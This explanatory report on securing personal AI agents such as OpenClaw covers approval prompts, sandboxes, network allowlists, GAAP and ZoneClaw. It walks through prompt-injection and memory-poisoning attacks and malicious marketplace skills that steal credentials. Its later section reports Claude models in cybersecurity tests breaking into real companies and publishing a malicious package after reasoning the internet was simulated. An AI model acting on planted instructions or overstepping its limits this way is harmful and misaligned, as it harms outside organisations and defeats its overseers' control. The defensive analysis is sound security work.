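Labels therefore reduce the owner's work, a benefit that doesn't show up when only completed tasks are compared. Prudentia needs fewer approvals than FIDES, partly because it takes the policies into account when it plans. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many, 19.2 against 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

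Zhong and colleagues found a similar reduction in 37 tasks involving private data. An agent that always asked the user did so needlessly in 11 tasks, compared with 3 or 6 for RTBAS, depending on the screener. In 4 tasks, RTBAS should have asked but instead continued with the private data blanked out.

Prudentia can also prompt the owner to endorse a whole piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the owner answers one question instead of ten. But a careless answer does more damage, because everything in the email becomes trusted, including any instruction the owner overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

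These counts rest on assumptions about how people behave, not on measurements. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the owner would approve every request in a task that ended well, and would notice and stop an attack. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who never allows payments to just anyone and always rejects a malicious address. Their result was zero with this perfect review and 1.0% with no review. Most owners are probably somewhere in between, and may get worse at reviewing with practice.

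Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people become so used to security prompts that they approve them without much thought. An agent's prompts are likely to cause this fatigue because nearly all of them are legitimate. If an owner gets ten requests a day and one in a thousand is malicious, the owner will approve legitimate requests for about 100 days, on average, before the first malicious one arrives. Other owners may avoid the prompts altogether, like the OpenClaw operator who downgraded because of them.

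Fewer and better prompts should help. An attacker may influence the text the owner sees, for instance by giving a stolen file a harmless name. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts show the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change. The mail assistant could ask, "Send two letters from your bank to this address? The address comes from an email by someone you have never written to." Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts, and whether people would read them, to future work.

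## Confining the machine, the network and the agent's own files

Label checks, policy monitors and approval prompts mostly act on requests that the model makes through its tools. They have no effect on a program that a skill starts by itself, and they give little protection to an owner who approves everything without reading. The outermost defence is the machine on which the agent runs. Regardless of the model's output, the machine determines which files the agent's programs can open, which addresses they can contact, which passwords they hold and whose accounts they use.

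### Five limits and the bank's letters

OpenClaw can run the agent's commands, file edits and browser in a sandbox. The gateway always stays on the host machine, and commands with "elevated" permission run outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the result as "not a perfect security boundary". A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, so it isolates the agent more strongly.

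A network list names the addresses that the agent's programs may contact and blocks all others. A University of Cambridge guide describes starting with a list that blocks everything and adding addresses only when a project needs them. OpenClaw's Docker sandbox is stricter, with no outgoing network connection unless the owner turns one on.

Owners can also keep credentials, such as passwords and access keys, away from the agent. Docker (2026), which makes sandboxing software, describes a network proxy that adds the key for the language model service to each request after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent can use the service without holding the key, so it can't leak the key. Short-lived credentials, which expire after perhaps an hour, limit the damage if they leak. Finally, owners can give the agent its own accounts instead of lending it theirs.

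The table applies these limits to the theft of the bank's letters. The separate mailbox receives only the school mail the owner forwards to it.

| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| File and process sandbox | Theft or deletion of other files on the owner's machine | The bank's letters, which the assistant opens with its mail tool |
| Network list | An upload to the attacker's own website | An email to the attacker through the owner's mail server |
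| Credentials kept in a proxy | Theft of the mail password | Any request the assistant makes while the attack is going on |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | The theft itself, which takes seconds |
| Separate mailbox | The theft, because the letters aren't there | Leaks of the school mail, and emails in the assistant's own name |

Four of the five limits fail to stop the theft because the attack uses only things the assistant needs for its job. The list of permitted network addresses has to include the mail server, which will deliver a message to anyone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real case in which a group of malicious skills sent stolen cryptocurrency keys out through Telegram's interface for bots. An owner who talks to an agent on Telegram may have to permit the same address, and a list of addresses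 can't block the thief's chat without also blocking the owner's.

Narrower credentials would do more than hidden or short-lived ones. If the mail server gave the assistant a credential that could read only new messages, the assistant's search for the bank's letters would fail however convincing the attacker's delivery notice was. The separate mailbox would also block the search, but the assistant could then no longer summarise all the owner's mail.

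### Skills that run their own code

These limits work much better against malicious skills. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. A larger scan by Bitdefender found more than 824 among over 10,700. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

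Many of these skills looked like ordinary add-ons but came with instructions for the agent or its owner to install another program first. That program searched the computer for browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A policy monitor could have blocked the command that started the program, but neither the monitor nor the model could check what the program did once it was running.

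*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes skills as carrying little or no executable code. That is consistent with these attacks, in which the harmful program usually came from another site. Hosting the program elsewhere makes skills hard to screen, because a publisher can replace the program after the skill has passed inspection.

ClawHub responded to the first attacks by adding automatic scanning, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked. Two installed programs that steal passwords, and a third got past the scanners because its publisher had inflated a file beyond the size many scanners will process. A fourth sent users who asked for financial advice to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that favoured its operator. OpenClaw removed all five after Unit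 42 reported them.

By June, ClawHub listed 65,175 skills. Xiong and Zhang found that its three scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. For the same study, two people reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Individual scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. These aren't detection rates for malware, because the reviewers' standard was broader than malice and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. But an owner would be unwise to treat a clean scan as proof that a skill is safe.

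A sandbox can protect the owner even if nobody recognises the skill as malicious. If the skill's commands run in a sandbox with no outgoing network access, the download fails. A harmful program already in the skill's folder would have no access to the owner's browser passwords and no way to send data out. The sandbox doesn't protect an owner who follows the skill's instructions and pastes a command into their own terminal, because that command runs outside it. A list of permitted sites is also a weak defence against the commission scheme, because an owner who wanted the financial advice would probably add the publisher's site.

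### Permission for each piece of data

A network list controls where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. Stanley, Verma and colleagues built GAAP to control both (*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, April 2026). GAAP uses information-flow control but, unlike CaMeL and FIDES, doesn't require a trustworthy planner. Stanley and colleagues assume that an attacker may control everything the model writes.

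In the mail assistant, GAAP would work like this:

1. The model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan can refer to private data by name, such as "date of birth", without the model ever seeing the value.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with the private item it came from. Emails and files get labels too.
3. Before a tool sends anything out, the interpreter looks for a decision by the owner about that item and that recipient.
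4. If there is none, GAAP pauses and asks the owner. It can save the answer for next time.

If the delivery notice tricks the model into writing a plan that emails the bank's letters to the attacker, GAAP finds no permission to send them there and waits for the owner to wake up.

GAAP also keeps a log of what it has sent to each outside service. Suppose the agent gives an airline the owner's passport number at check-in, and the owner later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number. Because the log shows that the airline has the number, GAAP prompts the owner for permission to share it with the friend. CaMeL and FIDES stop tracking such data when a task ends.

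Someone has to describe each tool for GAAP, including who receives the data and what may come back later. A wrong description could let data out without GAAP asking first. A poor one might lead GAAP to ask whether to share all the owner's files with everyone reachable by email, when a good one would have it ask whether to send one file to one address. Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write and check these descriptions in public, much as they do for widely used security software.

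Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with 48 tools, trying seven attacks on every task. None of the attacks got private data out. Against an unprotected agent using the same model, GPT-5.6-Sol, all seven worked on at least some tasks, and five worked against an agent whose tool calls a second model had to approve. The researchers built the test themselves, but GAAP's perfect score is due more to its interpreter than to their choice of attacks, because the interpreter refuses every transfer the owner hasn't permitted, however the attacker words the request.

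GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent, but none failed because of a refused permission. It did about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. GAAP handles the open-ended tasks better than CaMeL because the model can see some results, with the owner's permission, and write a new plan. On both benchmarks, however, the researchers assumed the owner approved every transfer, so these results don't show how refusals would affect performance.

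Running the two benchmarks with GAAP cost 2.9 times as much as with the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. In a separate run of 100 tasks, the owner received 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when GAAP didn't save answers. Eighty of those tasks were variations on the other 20, which made saved answers unusually useful. An owner with more varied requests would probably get more questions.

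GAAP protects only the secrecy of data, so a planted instruction could still make the assistant delete mail or act on false information. In one AgentDojo or AgentDyn task, a model that had to find a password-reset email chose one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that address. Saved permissions also apply regardless of why the agent is sending the data. If the owner has allowed the bank's letters to go to an online document service, an injected instruction could make the agent put them in a document the attacker can read, unless the tool's description treats each document as a separate recipient.

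### Zones for memory and instructions

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent a stranger's claim from becoming one of the agent's own working rules. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by dividing OpenClaw's files by how much authority they have. They first put a harmless writing habit into an agent's memory, and the agent followed it as a rule in 14 of 30 tasks, although no one had asked for it.

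ZoneClaw has three zones:

- The policy zone is AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions, which no part of the agent may edit.
- The trusted zone is MEMORY.md and TOOLS.md, on which the agent may rely when it acts.
- The untrusted zone is a new file, OBSERVATIONS.md, for claims from emails, websites and chats, each with its source.

Four separate roles work with these files. An observer reads outside content and can write only to the untrusted file. A gatekeeper compares each new claim with the policy and trusted files, and is the only role that can move a claim into the trusted zone. A planner and an executor do the owner's work without reading the untrusted file. The description of the zones doesn't mention the persona file, SOUL.md. That file would fit best in the policy zone, but the agent then couldn't act on the invitation in OpenClaw's template to revise its own persona.

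The main test used four attacks and four models. In one attack, the agent reads an email posing as a notice from the IT department, which says that all outgoing mail must be blind-copied to an archive address that belongs to the attacker. In the next session, the owner asks the agent to send a colleague an ordinary update. The other attacks add a second destination for chat posts, replace an official documentation site with a false one, or name the wrong shop for a purchase.

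Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials. With ZoneClaw, they succeeded in 6, all with Qwen3.7-Plus and the false documentation site, and the agent completed the owner's task in 458 trials. Ma and colleagues also tested the reader-and-actor design that Cheng and Tsao had developed for OpenClaw. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced successful attacks from 97 to 60 in 120 trials. A false rule about where to send things can remain in a structured summary because it reads like useful information. Cheng and Tsao might have got better results, since Ma and colleagues adapted the design to their own test.

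ZoneClaw interferes much less with learning than the file protection that blocked nearly all legitimate memory updates. The gatekeeper moved all three new facts into the trusted zone in each of 30 trials with only harmless emails, and never moved the attacker's rule there in 30 trials with only a malicious email.

The harmless facts were a travel code, a project name and a technical label, so the test doesn't show how the gatekeeper handles a genuine change in procedure. If the school emailed to announce a new email address, the message would look much like an attack and nothing in the trusted files would confirm it, so the owner would probably have to.

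The gatekeeper is a language model, but its access to trusted files seems to matter more than its judgement. When Ma and colleagues had it assess claims without those files, it promoted the attacker's claim in 46 of 60 trials. The agent acted on the claim in only 5 of them, because other parts of the system caught most of the mistakes. Two attacks written with full knowledge of ZoneClaw failed in all 30 trials. One used a fake approval, and the other split the rule between two emails. Those 30 trials covered only one model and the hidden-copy attack.

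On 30 ordinary office tasks, the average score was 47.0% with ZoneClaw and 50.6% without it, too small a difference to rule out chance. ZoneClaw also took more than twice as long as an undefended agent in the one scenario the researchers timed, because its roles mostly wait for one another.

The prototype enforces its zones inside OpenClaw by limiting the files and tools available to each role. It doesn't use the operating system's file permissions. A malicious skill's script running on the host could therefore write directly to MEMORY.md and bypass the gatekeeper. To prevent that, the owner would need to make AGENTS.md read-only for the agent's account and run skills in a sandbox that can't change the memory files.

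### The tests that were connected to the internet

An owner who sets up these barriers still has to check that they are in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

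In the earliest incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the other three. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

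In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation.

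In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed the prompt. By September it had changed its view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned the possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

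Both explanations can be right. A more careful model would have stopped, and with a closed connection the careless models would have done much less harm. The false sentence in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. The company now asks partners to verify the sandbox before every test, let the model try to escape it under close supervision, and keep access keys outside it. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if a missing barrier makes the claim of no access false.

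An OpenClaw owner can run a command that reports whether a session is in a sandbox and which tools it may use. This is better than trusting a line in the system prompt, but testing the limits directly is better still. From inside the sandbox, the owner can try to open a file outside the agent's folder and a website that isn't on the network allowlist. Both attempts should fail. The tests are worth repeating after updates, since OpenClaw's defaults change.

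Such a test finds access that was left open, but not unknown software flaws. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Live monitoring of network traffic may catch an escape that earlier testing couldn't predict. Anthropic found that monitors which read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. In tests, Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

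### Who the barrier protects

Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, and that separation held. The tests still harmed other organisations, and the first two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion. MJ Rathbun's sandbox likewise protected the operator's data but did not protect Scott Shambaugh.

Keeping an agent away from its owner's files is fairly easy, because it can often do its job without most of them. Protecting outsiders is harder, because it requires limits on what the agent sends and publishes, and owners often run an agent to do exactly those things. Even with the owner's tax records on another machine, the mail assistant could send a thousand abusive emails through a server it is allowed to contact. A cap on messages per hour and a list of approved recipients would limit such abuse, but the owner may have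 little reason to set them up, because most of the harm would fall on other people.
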